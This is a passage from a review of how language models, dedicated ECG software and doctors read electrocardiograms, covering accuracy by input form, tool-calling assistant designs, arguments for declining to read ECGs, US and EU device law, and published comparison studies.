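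The similarity scores don't reliably show whether the two readings agree on the diagnosis. ECG-R1 without random removal scored 0.92 for similarity of meaning, although fewer than two in five of its waveform-only claims earned credit. Two ECG reports can use nearly the same vocabulary and structure but reach opposite conclusions. A clinic would learn more from the share of patients whose diagnosis changes when the model receives the same ECG in the other form.

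### Why accuracy has to be stated for each form

Suppose a developer sold the version of ECG-R1 without random removal and advertised its 82% accuracy. A hospital that supplied only waveforms would get 37% accuracy, though the reports could look just as complete. The advertised figure would be true, but it would not apply to the inputs that hospital uses.

A hospital with waveform files can avoid this failure by plotting the waveform and submitting both the file and the picture, as the researchers did. A clinic that has only paper can't recover the waveform without digitising the page, so it needs to know the model's accuracy on pictures alone, which should be measured on photographs and scans of real printouts. GEM and ECG-R1 were trained on pictures plotted from the signal, and PULSE's results show that accuracy on clean plots doesn't always carry over to photographed printouts.

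*HeartcareGPT* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a partial example of how to report results for the two forms separately. Its system also has separate encoders and projections for waveforms and pictures, and its data include 12,170 ECG reports from hospitals as well as public waveforms. Its benchmark scores the two kinds of question separately. GPT-5 answered 29.9% of the diagnosis questions correctly on waveforms and 41.4% on pictures. Averaging these to about 36% would overstate GPT-5's accuracy on waveforms and understate it on pictures.

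Another approach uses both the waveform and the picture in training but needs only the picture afterwards. *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments* (2026) describes an image encoder trained to produce vectors that match those of the original waveform and of the written report. Unlike GEM, this method directly aligns the image and waveform vectors. A clinic with only paper ECGs would therefore be using the model as its developers intended.

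Even separate figures for each form of ECG can hide a weakness in one measurement. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that ECG-R1 still has difficulty estimating the QT interval because its training text gives too few numerical values. A doctor checking whether a drug has dangerously lengthened that interval would need to know the model's error in milliseconds on the form of ECG the clinic has.

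## The case for keeping the language model out of the reading

Most hospital ECG machines already print a QT interval at the top of the page, along with the heart rate, the other intervals and a suggested diagnosis. Software inside the machine calculates these from the voltages within seconds, without a language model. Some people therefore think a language model should not read ECGs, whether from a picture or a waveform. Some of them want dedicated ECG software to read the recording and the assistant to fetch the result, explain it and combine it with the rest of the patient's record. Others want the assistant to decline and send the ECG to a clinician.

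### Software that only reads ECGs

Older ECG programs apply written rules. The software finds each QRS complex by its steep slope, lines up the beats and averages them to reduce noise. It then marks where each wave starts and ends, measures the intervals and heights, and checks the measurements against the limits for each condition, such as first-degree block. The same recording always gives the same result, and a doctor can trace a diagnosis back to a measurement. But noise or a very low P wave can cause the software to misplace the marks, which makes every rule that uses them unreliable.

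Companies still sell software for these basic steps. *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library* (Hodson, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a new library from Monebo in October 2026. The library detects QRS complexes and extra beats, measures heart rate and analyses rhythm. Manufacturers build it into their own ECG devices. "Cleared" means that the FDA found the library substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. The makers of 51 later devices traced their products' equivalence back to Monebo's earlier libraries.

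Newer programs are neural networks that learn from labelled ECGs. Queen of Hearts, from the Slovak company Powerful Medical, looks for signs of an acutely blocked coronary artery. According to the company's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG*, the training labels came from blood tests and angiography (an X-ray examination of the arteries), not from doctors' readings of the ECG alone. The network could therefore learn signs that the STEMI criteria leave out. It gives a confidence score for each type of heart attack and highlights the parts of the trace that influenced the result.

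Queen of Hearts reads ECGs from a picture, which a doctor can take with a phone. An assistant that accepts only images could therefore pass the photograph to software trained and tested to read ECGs, so the language model wouldn't have to read the ECG itself even when the waveform isn't available.

Powerful Medical's *PMcardio Is the World’s First Certified AI-Powered Medical Device* (2023) announced the launch of Queen of Hearts as a certified device. US authorisation took almost three more years, and the company announced it in September 2026 in *Powerful Medical Receives FDA De Novo Approval for PMcardio Queen of Hearts* (2026). De Novo is the FDA's route for devices with no equivalent on the market. The company's other modules, including the one that reads rhythms and measures intervals, remain investigational in the US.

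ECG Buddy, a South Korean app, also reads pictures of ECGs. It reports the rhythm and gives risk scores for emergencies such as heart attacks. South Korea's regulator has approved it, but its status in the US and the EU is unclear.

The number of conditions each product reports varies widely. AliveCor (2026) announced in January that the FDA had cleared the software for its handheld 12-lead device to report 39 findings. Tempus ECG-PH reports one, signs of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs (pulmonary hypertension). The FDA cleared the Tempus product on 21 August 2026, nearly nine months after the company applied (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026).

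| Software | Input | What it reports | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monebo's Kinetic library | Waveform | Heart rate, extra beats, rhythm | FDA clearance, October 2026 |
| AliveCor's KAI 12L | Waveform | 39 findings | FDA clearance, January 2026 |
| Tempus ECG-PH | 12-lead recording | Signs of pulmonary hypertension | FDA clearance, August 2026 |
| Queen of Hearts | Picture | Signs of a blocked coronary artery | FDA De Novo authorisation, EU class IIb |
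| ECG Buddy | Picture | Rhythm, risk scores for emergencies | Approved in South Korea, US and EU unclear |

### One call by an assistant

Suppose a doctor uploads an ECG file and asks whether a 70-year-old patient can safely start clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can lengthen the QT interval. The language model can't open the file, but its developer has given it a short description of an ECG program, including the files the program accepts and the findings it returns.

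The model writes a structured request that names the program and the file. Ordinary software, outside the model, recognises the request and runs the program on all 60,000 voltages. The program might return these findings:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Rhythm | Normal |
| Heart rate | 75 beats a minute |
| PR interval | 176 ms |
| QRS duration | 94 ms |
| QT interval | 440 ms |
| Corrected QT interval | 492 ms |
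| Signal quality | Good in all 12 leads |
| Blocked coronary artery | Not assessed |

At 75 beats a minute, the time between beats is 0.8 seconds, so the corrected QT interval is 440 / √0.8 = 492 ms. That is clearly long, and close to the 500 ms that many doctors treat as high risk.

The software then adds the findings to the language model's input as text, using perhaps 100 tokens. The model combines them with the patient's record, which may list a low potassium level or another drug that lengthens the QT interval. It can then advise the doctor to check the measurement and consider a different antibiotic. This advice requires both systems, because the ECG program has no information about the antibiotic and the language model can't measure the interval.

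In their review *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence*, Khan, Nayfeh and colleagues (2026) argue for this division of labour. They describe ECG models as "signal-level interpreters" and medical language models as "reasoning backbones", which relate a finding to the patient's history and medicines and to treatment guidelines. The review is an outlook on the field and doesn't test a working assistant. They also include in the same trend designs like ECG-LLM's, in which the language model receives an encoder's vectors.

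A doctor can compare a finding from separate ECG software, such as "corrected QT 492 ms", with the trace, but nobody can check a list of vectors by looking at it. Such software is also easier to keep stable. Powerful Medical describes Queen of Hearts as a locked algorithm that doesn't change during clinical use, while developers replace general language models every few months. If an assistant calls a locked program, a new language model can change how the assistant explains the ECG findings but not the findings themselves.

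Some hospitals can already fetch results this way without a language model. *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026) describes an ECG management system that has brought in results from other companies' programs since June 2026. The first program, from Bunkerhill Health, detects a weakly pumping heart from a routine ECG. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays hospitals about $136 for each such outpatient assessment, so they can recover some of the cost. An assistant could in principle call the same programs.

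### LuminaECG, a half-way design

*Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ECG agents" differently, for LuminaECG, whose language model reads the ECG itself instead of calling a program for the diagnosis. Software first draws the waveform on standard grid paper, finds the start and end of each P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and colours the waves. A small vision-language model with 2 billion parameters then looks at the coloured picture and writes a report with measurements and diagnoses.

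The colours help with the hardest step for general models, which is finding the evidence for a diagnosis in a particular ECG. Gao and colleagues point out that a model may be able to define atrial fibrillation and still fail at this step. LuminaECG's estimates of the PR interval were off by an average of 9 ms, compared with about 25 ms for the best general models.

Once software has found the start of the P wave and the start of the QRS complex, it can calculate the PR interval with a single subtraction. LuminaECG's language model instead estimates the interval from a picture, although the software could have passed it the number. Even a 9 ms error could move a patient with an interval of 195 ms across the 200 ms limit. A tool-calling assistant would avoid this additional error, but it would still be affected by any mistake in the software's marks.

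LuminaECG, a language model trained to write full reports, has the advantage of being able to describe what it finds in its own words. Gao and colleagues object that conventional ECG classifiers can only choose from a fixed list of labels, don't point to the evidence for a label, and lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar machines and populations. Queen of Hearts partly addresses the lack of evidence by highlighting the trace, but it can't report a condition that its makers left off its list.

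### How a correct result can still lead to a wrong answer

The assistant may misstate what the ECG program found. A language model writes its answer token by token, so it could turn 492 ms into 429 ms, a normal value. Developers can guard against this by displaying the program's findings unchanged beside the answer and having ordinary software compare every number in the answer with those findings.

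That check wouldn't catch a wrong inference. In the example above, the program did not assess whether an artery was blocked. If the assistant writes that the ECG shows no sign of a heart attack, the patient could be in danger even if every number in the answer is right. The assistant has to report what the program didn't look for, and "not assessed" is easy to leave out of a short, reassuring summary.

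If the user uploads a photograph of the ECG, a vision-language model may also override the ECG software's result with its own reading. Telling the model never to contradict the software could prevent this, but it would be risky because the software makes mistakes that the patient's symptoms may reveal.

A calculation shows how much the symptoms matter. Suppose a program detects blocked arteries as well as the wider OMI signs do in the pooled studies, with a sensitivity of 78.1% and a specificity of 94.4%. Among emergency patients with chest pain, of whom 1.9% have a blocked artery, a negative result leaves a risk of

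(0.019 × 0.219) / (0.019 × 0.219 + 0.981 × 0.944) = 0.45%

or about one in 220. For a patient whose history and symptoms put the risk at 30% beforehand, the same negative result leaves a risk of 9%. This assumes that the program is equally accurate in both groups. An assistant that knows the history could therefore recommend another ECG in 15 minutes for the high-risk patient without disputing the reading. An assistant that simply repeated "negative" would give both patients the same reassurance.

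An assistant that relays the ECG software's results also relays its errors, and can add more. If the software catches 95% of cases and the assistant correctly reports 98% of those, the user learns of about 93% of cases (0.95 × 0.98). Developers therefore need to test the software and the assistant together, because a regulator's decision about the ECG software covers only that software.

### Narrow coverage

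An assistant that relies on dedicated software must also check that the software is suitable for the patient. *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) lists the limits on Tempus ECG-PH. It is for patients aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness and no known pulmonary hypertension. The recording must come from a healthcare facility, and the patient must not have a paced rhythm. An assistant that sent it a 35-year-old's ECG would get a yes or no that nobody has validated for patients that young. Simple code could check the age, but the symptoms may appear only in the doctor's notes, where a language model is well suited to finding them.

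A program can cover many findings, as AliveCor's does with 39, but a long list of common findings may still omit the one that matters. Covering blocked arteries, weak pumping and pulmonary hypertension takes several programs, and combining them increases false alarms. If ten programs each correctly clear 95% of healthy people, and their errors are independent, all ten will clear only 60% of those people (0.95¹⁰), and the other 40% will get at least one false alarm. An assistant should therefore call only the programs that fit the question.

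### Declining and sending the ECG to a clinician

The case for declining starts from the long-standing professional rule that a physician must check every computer reading of an ECG. The American Heart Association and its partner societies include this requirement in their 2007 recommendations, which treat computer readings as an aid. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026) likewise note in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* that conventional ECG programs need physician supervision because of their diagnostic limitations. They cite a paper by Estes, who calls computer interpretation a "supplement not a substitute" in its title.

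Regulators' decisions haven't removed the need for a doctor to check the software's reading. Powerful Medical calls Queen of Hearts a decision-support tool and "not a standalone diagnostic system", and leaves responsibility for the final decision with the clinician. Doctors should read the Tempus result together with the original ECG, the symptoms and other tests. If software with years of ECG-specific development needs a doctor's check, there is much less reason to let a general assistant with no ECG training work without one.

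Akar and colleagues come close to recommending refusal. They conclude that general language models are not suitable for diagnosing blocked arteries on their own and should have at most a supporting role under human supervision. One reason is that the chatbots they tested gave different answers when asked about the same ECG again, whereas Queen of Hearts gives the same output each time.

Developers' own statements of intended use also support keeping the language model out of the reading. In the MedGemma 1 model card, Google states that all outputs are preliminary and "require independent verification". Google also warns that the model can be wrong even about the kinds of image that make up much of its training data. That warning applies more strongly to ECGs, which are not among those kinds.

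MedGemma's model card is written for developers. It doesn't stop the model from answering, and a patient who uses an app built on MedGemma will probably never read it. Google makes developers responsible for adapting and validating the model for their own use. If a developer forgets about ECGs, the app will interpret them even though nobody decided that it should. The app will decline only if someone builds that in, for example by training the model to recognise a picture of an ECG and stop.

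A useful refusal connects the user with someone who can help. It could tell a person with chest pain to call an ambulance, or send a doctor's question to the cardiologist on call, along with the ECG, the symptoms and the time they began. If the patient may have a blocked artery, the refusal must also be quick, because the ACC/AHA target for interpreting the ECG is 10 minutes from first contact. An assistant that asks questions for several of those minutes before declining has done harm.

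### When no reader is at hand

The main objection to having the model decline to read an ECG is that there may be nobody to send it to. In a remote clinic at night, a refusal could leave the ECG unread until morning, and some patients with a blocked artery would die or lose heart muscle that treatment could have saved.

Whether an imperfect reading is better than a refusal depends on what patients do next. Let s be the share of blocked arteries that the reader catches, and suppose that every patient with an alarm gets emergency care. Let q be the share of patients with a missed blockage who seek emergency care anyway, and p the share of patients with a blockage who would seek it after a refusal. Reading gets more of them to care if

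s + (1 − s)q > p

Suppose the assistant catches half the blockages, every patient it warns goes to hospital, and only 20% of those it wrongly reassures still go. Then 60% of patients with a blockage get care (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6). In a city, refusing to read the ECG and firmly advising patients to call an ambulance might get 80% of them to hospital, so with the reading 20 fewer in every 100 would get care. If the nearest hospital is hours away and only 30% would go on that advice alone, the reading doubles the number who get care.

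The formula leaves out false alarms, which could tie up the only ambulance with healthy people. But it shows that the same assistant can save lives in one place and lead to deaths in another, so a single worldwide policy of reading or refusing will be wrong in some places.

Dedicated software changes the calculation considerably. Queen of Hearts caught 23 of the 24 blocked arteries in Akar and colleagues' small test, and setting s to 0.96 raises the left side to about 0.97. A remote clinic with a phone and a nurse would probably do better with such a program than with a general assistant or a refusal. But the conditions of use assume a clinician who can weigh the result, and the places that most need the program are the least likely to have one.

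### What US and EU law require

In the US, software intended for diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from that definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

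- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system".
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

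Software that fails any one of these criteria doesn't qualify for the exclusion. The FDA names the ECG waveform and the QRS complex as examples of patterns, so a program that uses them to detect heart rate or an abnormal rhythm is a device. An assistant that reads a photograph of an ECG probably fails too, because the photograph contains the waveform and the FDA treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if it wasn't taken for that purpose.

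The 2026 guidance leaves these basic rules in place. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out the clarification that separate measurements, such as the blood pressure at each clinic visit, generally don't form a pattern by themselves. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. The guidance describes the FDA's current thinking and isn't binding.

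How the FDA would classify an assistant that calls ECG software depends largely on what the language model receives. The FDA counts an ECG report with a clinician's note of atrial fibrillation as medical information, and results from a legally marketed device can also count. The table applies the FDA's criteria to several possible assistants. These classifications are inferences from the guidance, and the FDA could classify a real product differently.

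| What the assistant does | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|
| Analyses a chest X-ray | Device |
| Analyses an ECG waveform | Device |
| Analyses a photograph of an ECG | Device |
| Takes a written diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and lists treatment options for a doctor | Can be outside the device rules |
| Gives the same recommendations to a patient | Device |
| Takes written ECG findings and advises on a suspected heart attack within minutes | Device |

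The last case fails because the FDA doesn't think a clinician has time to review the basis for urgent advice. It also warns that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A tool-calling assistant may therefore be exempt from the device rules when it helps plan treatment for a known rhythm problem, but not in an emergency, when a correct ECG reading matters most. It is also unclear whether an assistant that accepts an ECG file only to pass it on has "acquired" a signal. If it has, the assistant is a device even if its language model receives only text.

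An assistant that declines to interpret ECGs avoids analysing the signal, but it could still be a medical device if it advises patients about their symptoms. Under separate policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software. General chatbots are harder to classify because their legal status depends on their intended use. A company that doesn't promote its chatbot for ECGs can argue that reading them is not an intended use, even though the chatbot will read any ECG a user uploads.

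The result is similar under EU law. The Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, and assigns it a risk class based on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs such decisions is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if an error could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess products in all three classes. Powerful Medical lists Queen of Hearts as class IIb.

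US and EU device law can't be the reason developers offer X-ray reading but not ECG reading. The US criterion treats images and signals alike, and the EU classes depend on the decision at stake. If device law had deterred Google from reading ECGs, it should have deterred it from reading chest X-rays too. The FDA has also cleared ECG software from Monebo, AliveCor and Tempus. US law does give developers a reason to prefer written reports to raw images or signals, but that reason applies to X-rays as much as to ECGs.

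## How accurately ECGs are read: general models, dedicated software and doctors

The case for keeping language models away from ECGs depends on dedicated software reading them more accurately. Supporters of models specially trained on ECG pictures or waveforms can agree that general chatbots read ECGs badly, because those chatbots lack that training. Most published comparisons test general chatbots on ECG pictures. The most informative comparisons concern heart attacks, because angiography can show whether an artery was blocked, independently of how anyone read the ECG.

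### Blocked arteries

In February 2026, Akar and colleagues compared software, chatbots and doctors on the ECGs of 36 patients sent for emergency angiography, 24 of whom had a blocked artery. Queen of Hearts, the dedicated program that works from photographs, read each ECG once. ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro read each one five times in separate chats. Five emergency specialists and five residents (doctors still training in the specialty) also read the ECGs. The study used the majority answer for each chatbot and each group of doctors.

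| Reader | Blocked arteries caught, of 24 | False alarms, of 12 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 4 | 95.8% | 66.7% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 1 | 54.2% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 6 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency specialists | 16 | 1 | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| Emergency residents | 15 | 6 | 62.5% | 50.0% |

Queen of Hearts had significantly higher sensitivity than every other reader, but it raised more false alarms than the specialists or ChatGPT. It read 86.1% of the ECGs correctly, compared with 75.0% for the specialists, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. The AUC was 0.96 for Queen of Hearts, 0.81 for ChatGPT and 0.62 for Gemini.

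The wording of the question may have exaggerated the software's lead. The researchers asked the doctors and chatbots whether there was a blockage "causing a STEMI", but marked the answers against angiography. A doctor who correctly applied the STEMI criteria would therefore be marked wrong if an artery was blocked but the ECG didn't show enough ST elevation. Queen of Hearts is designed to detect blocked arteries whether or not the ECG meets those criteria.

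### The same results in 100 patients

Two-thirds of the patients in this study had a blocked artery, a far higher share than in any emergency department. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients have one. At its error rates in this study, Queen of Hearts would miss 10 × 1/24 = 0.4 of them and raise 90 × 4/12 = 30 false alarms. The table shows the same calculation for the other readers.

| Reader | Missed, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 | Share of alarms that are correct |
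|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 0.4 | 30 | 24% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.2 | 45 | 11% |
| Emergency specialists | 3.3 | 7.5 | 47% |
| Emergency residents | 3.8 | 45 | 12% |

ChatGPT would raise as many false alarms as the specialists and miss about one more patient. Gemini would miss four of the ten patients with a blockage and raise false alarms for half of those without one, so neither its positive nor its negative results would be very useful. Queen of Hearts would miss almost nobody, but three in four of its alarms would be false.

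The false alarm counts are probably overestimates for all the readers, because doctors had already suspected a heart attack in all 12 patients without a blockage, so many of their ECGs looked like one. Most ECGs from ordinary patients with chest pain are easier to recognise as negative. With only 12 such patients, the 95% confidence interval for Queen of Hearts' specificity is wide, from 35% to 90%, which means 9 to 59 false alarms in this example. Its sensitivity is more certain, at 79% to nearly 100%, which means at most about two missed patients.

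In practice, doctors don't send patients for emergency treatment based on the ECG alone. *ChatGPT Assisted ECG Interpretation Can Help in the STEMI Activation Pathway* (2026) puts false positives at 5–10% of emergency calls to the catheter laboratory, where cardiologists open blocked arteries. In the table, 53% of the specialists' alarms were false. The rate in practice is far lower, presumably because doctors also consider symptoms and repeat the ECG.

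### Chatbots that see heart attacks everywhere

ChatGPT 5.2 missed many blocked arteries but rarely raised a false alarm. Its predecessor, GPT-5, missed few but often raised false alarms in *Accuracy of GPT-5 and GPT-4o in diagnosing STEMI from 12-Lead ECGs* (Kokulu, Akay and Sert, 2026). The study tested doctors and chatbots on the ECGs of 117 patients with a STEMI confirmed by angiography and 117 patients of similar age and sex who had chest pain but no STEMI.

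GPT-5 caught 85.5% of the STEMIs, about as many as the cardiologists and emergency specialists. But it also reported a STEMI in 45.6% of the patients who had none, compared with 7.7% for the cardiologists and 13.1% for the emergency specialists. In a group of 100 patients, 10 of them with STEMIs, GPT-5 would miss one or two and raise 41 false alarms, while the cardiologists would miss about one and raise seven. These doctors did better than those in the 36-ECG study, probably because a STEMI is by definition the kind of heart attack that shows clearly on the ECG. Kokulu and Sert worked on both studies, so the two teams weren't fully independent.

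In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and Gemini 2.5 Pro with ECG Buddy, the South Korean app. They used a larger set of 928 ECG pictures from a heart hospital in Pakistan, 239 of them from patients with a heart attack.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
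| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 6.2% | 29.6% |
| ECG Buddy | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Answering "no heart attack" every time | 0% | 100% | 74.2% |

The chatbots rated how confident they were of a heart attack on a five-level scale. Gemini gave the highest rating, "definite", to about 646 of the 689 pictures from people without a heart attack.

ECG Buddy's 97% probably overstates how well it would do in an emergency department. The comparison group included 284 healthy people, who are easier to tell from heart attack patients than other patients with chest pain are. The collection labels each picture only with a category and has no blood tests or details of which part of the heart was damaged. The paper also lists ECG Buddy's maker, ARPI, as an affiliation. But these problems can't explain most of the large gap between ECG Buddy and the chatbots, because the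 chatbots were tested on the same pictures, including those from healthy people.

Whether a chatbot tends to call normal ECGs abnormal or abnormal ones normal seems to depend on the model, the question and the patients, and even the instructions can reverse the tendency. This makes its errors harder for a doctor to allow for than if they always went the same way. Engelstein, Ramon-Gonen and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of the GPT-4o Model in Interpreting Electrocardiogram Images for Cardiac Diagnostics*, asked GPT-4o to sort ECGs into normal and abnormal. With only a basic instruction, it identified every abnormal ECG but only 7% of the normal ones. With ten labelled examples and written guidance, it identified 97% of the normal ones but missed 30% of the abnormal ones.

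Accuracy rose from 53% to 83%, so the examples did more than shift the threshold. However, the ECGs were unusually clear, because the team had excluded patients with more than one diagnosis. When GPT-4o had to choose among six specific diagnoses, it was right at most 41% of the time, even with examples.

### Rhythms, intervals and other routine findings

Most ECGs are recorded for reasons other than a possible heart attack. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on the ECGs of 70 consecutive patients from a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen, Germany. The researchers removed the machine's printed measurements and diagnoses, then asked nine questions about each ECG. Two cardiologists agreed on the correct answers. The models were Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini 2.5,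 ChatGPT 4 and 5, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, as available in July and August 2025.

| Finding | Patients with it | Most found by any general model |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 9 | 1 |
| First-degree block | 9 | 2 |
| Long corrected QT interval | 22 | 10 |
| ST changes suggesting poor blood supply | 14 | 3 |
| Extra beats from the ventricles | 10 | 1 |
| Slow conduction through the ventricles | 25 | 21 |

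ChatGPT-4 found the 21 patients in the last row by reporting slow conduction in nearly everyone, including 41 of the 45 patients without it.

Across all nine questions, the models were right 69.5% to 78.3% of the time, less often than if they had always given the most common answer (79%). Balanced accuracy ranged from 50.1%, about the same as guessing, to 61.8% for ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 was also the slowest, typically taking 4.6 minutes to begin its answer. It once took 14 minutes, longer than the ACC/AHA's ten-minute target.

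PULSE, the language model trained on ECG pictures, reached a balanced accuracy of 64.4%, or 69.2% with a shorter prompt. It beat the general models, but by much less than the 21 to 33 points by which its developers found it beat GPT-4o on unfamiliar collections. PULSE did best on atrial fibrillation and extra beats. On six of the nine questions, including those about the PR interval, the QT interval and the ST segment, at least one general model did better with the same prompt. This fits the objection that a shrunken picture preserves the spacing of tall spikes better than small differences in length or height. The ward also prints its ECGs at 50 mm per second, which may have reduced the accuracy of a model trained mainly on standard printouts.

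The researchers also tested Grok-4 through another company's service, Perplexity, but had to drop it after Perplexity disclosed that a fault had sent some Grok-4 queries to ChatGPT-4 without users' knowledge. A conference abstract of the same study, *Performance of Generalist Multimodal Large Language Models in 12-Lead ECG Interpretation* (2026), still included Grok-4. Doctors who use a model through another company's service may also not know which model read the ECG.

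### The picture contains enough information

When a chatbot misreads an ECG image, the image may lack the necessary detail, or the chatbot may not have learned to use it. *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification* (Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki, 2026) compares general models with small trained networks on the same images to separate these explanations. The task was only to sort 1,488 ECGs from a Chinese hospital into normal and abnormal.

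GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. On images with the usual grid, GPT-5.2 labelled about 83% of the abnormal ECGs as abnormal and, judging by its precision, about 83% of the normal ones too. Four networks trained on 11,896 other ECGs from the same collection had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. They still reached about 0.85 on PTB-XL, a dataset they hadn't trained on. Three of the networks are widely used designs, including ResNet18, which has only 18 layers. The researchers built the fourth, LeadGroupECG, by adapting ResNet18 to group the leads by the part of the heart they cover.

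The result supports reading ECGs as pictures if the model has been trained on them. It also supports using dedicated software, since a small network with no language ability was enough for this task. But the task didn't include naming the abnormality, which is harder, and the images were clean plots without creases or glare.

GPT-5.2's AUC of 0.53 is hard to reconcile with the 0.81 for ChatGPT 5.2 on blocked arteries. The gap may be because Ahammad and colleagues allowed only a label and a confidence score, whereas Akar and colleagues had the model describe the trace first and averaged five attempts. The tasks also differ, because "abnormal" includes many subtle findings. ChatGPT may also have seen some of the 36 ECGs during training, since other researchers had published them online with a 2013 paper. None of these explanations has been tested.

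### Tests of models from 2026

Gao and colleagues tested more recent general models in the paper that introduced LuminaECG, their own small model. They counted how many of 2,569 important findings in PTB-XL appeared in each model's report. Claude Opus 4.7 reported 9.6%, GPT-5.4 7.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.1%, compared with 50.8% for LuminaECG. Claude and GPT erred mostly by reporting findings that weren't there, while Gemini erred mostly by leaving findings out.

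These percentages probably make the general models look worse than they are. By the same measure, ECG-R1 found only 1.1% of the important findings in MIMIC, although Jin and colleagues measured its diagnosis accuracy at about 80% on ECGs from that collection. The two measures differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the scoring depended heavily on the report's format or wording. The list of "urgent" findings also includes old heart attacks and thickened ventricles, which rarely need action within minutes.

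A more informative test compared LuminaECG with doctors and medical students on six common conditions in 827 Brazilian ECGs. LuminaECG's average F1 score was 0.840, compared with 0.817 for medical students, 0.829 for emergency residents and 0.862 for cardiology residents. Even a small language model with suitable training can therefore match junior doctors on a short list of conditions. Fully trained cardiologists and an earlier dedicated network both scored higher than LuminaECG.

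*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of 2026 models. It tested seven general models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, on 13 kinds of cardiology task, using records from a hospital in Shanghai. The models had their lowest average score, 17 out of 100, on reading ECG pictures, and the best model scored only 20. The same models averaged 86 for organising written test reports into a summary. This contrast is some of the best evidence for giving an assistant the written findings of ECG software.

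The exact scores deserve some caution. On the benchmark's multiple-choice ethics questions, the models averaged 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The researchers say faulty answer keys could be one reason and call for an expert audit of those questions. An audit of the ECG questions would be useful too. The ECG score also depends mostly on how many points from a reference answer the model mentions, so 17 out of 100 doesn't mean that 83% of the readings were wrong.

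### Asking twice

Most of these studies asked each model once per ECG. Repeated questions show a further problem, which researchers usually measure with kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is how often two answers to the same ECG agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

In the study of blocked arteries, κ was 0.49 for ChatGPT 5.2 and 0.24 for Gemini 3 Pro. If yes and no are equally common, Pₑ is 0.5, so two ChatGPT answers about the same ECG would agree about 75% of the time and two Gemini answers about 62%. The study's main results use the majority of five answers, which reduces some of this variation, so someone who asks only once may get a less reliable reading than those results suggest. The specialists' κ of 0.40 measures agreement between five different people, not whether one doctor would give the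 same answer twice.

A consistent model can still be inaccurate. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* (2026) compared five chatbots in March 2026 by showing each one 13 ECGs five times and asking about the rhythm, the main intervals and the shape of the waves.

| Model | Accuracy | Average κ |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | 64.9% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64.4% | 0.61 |
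| Grok 4.1 | 58.2% | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3% | 0.73 |

Claude was the most consistent model but the least accurate, so it often repeated the same mistake. A doctor who asked it twice and got the same answer could be wrongly reassured. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 75.6%, higher than any of the models. The test used only 13 ECGs, so the ranking could easily change in a larger one. In the STEMI study, GPT-5 was also consistent (κ = 0.76) but raised false alarms for nearly half of the patients without a STEMI.

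### How sure the models say they are

Doctors could use a low confidence score as a reason to ignore a doubtful reading, but only if scores are lower when the model is wrong. Akar and colleagues had both chatbots give a confidence score from 0% to 100% with every answer. Gemini's average score was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's averages were 75.1% and 72.7%. Differences this small don't help a doctor decide whether to trust a single answer.

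The Brier score combines confidence and correctness in one number. It is the average of

(p − y)²

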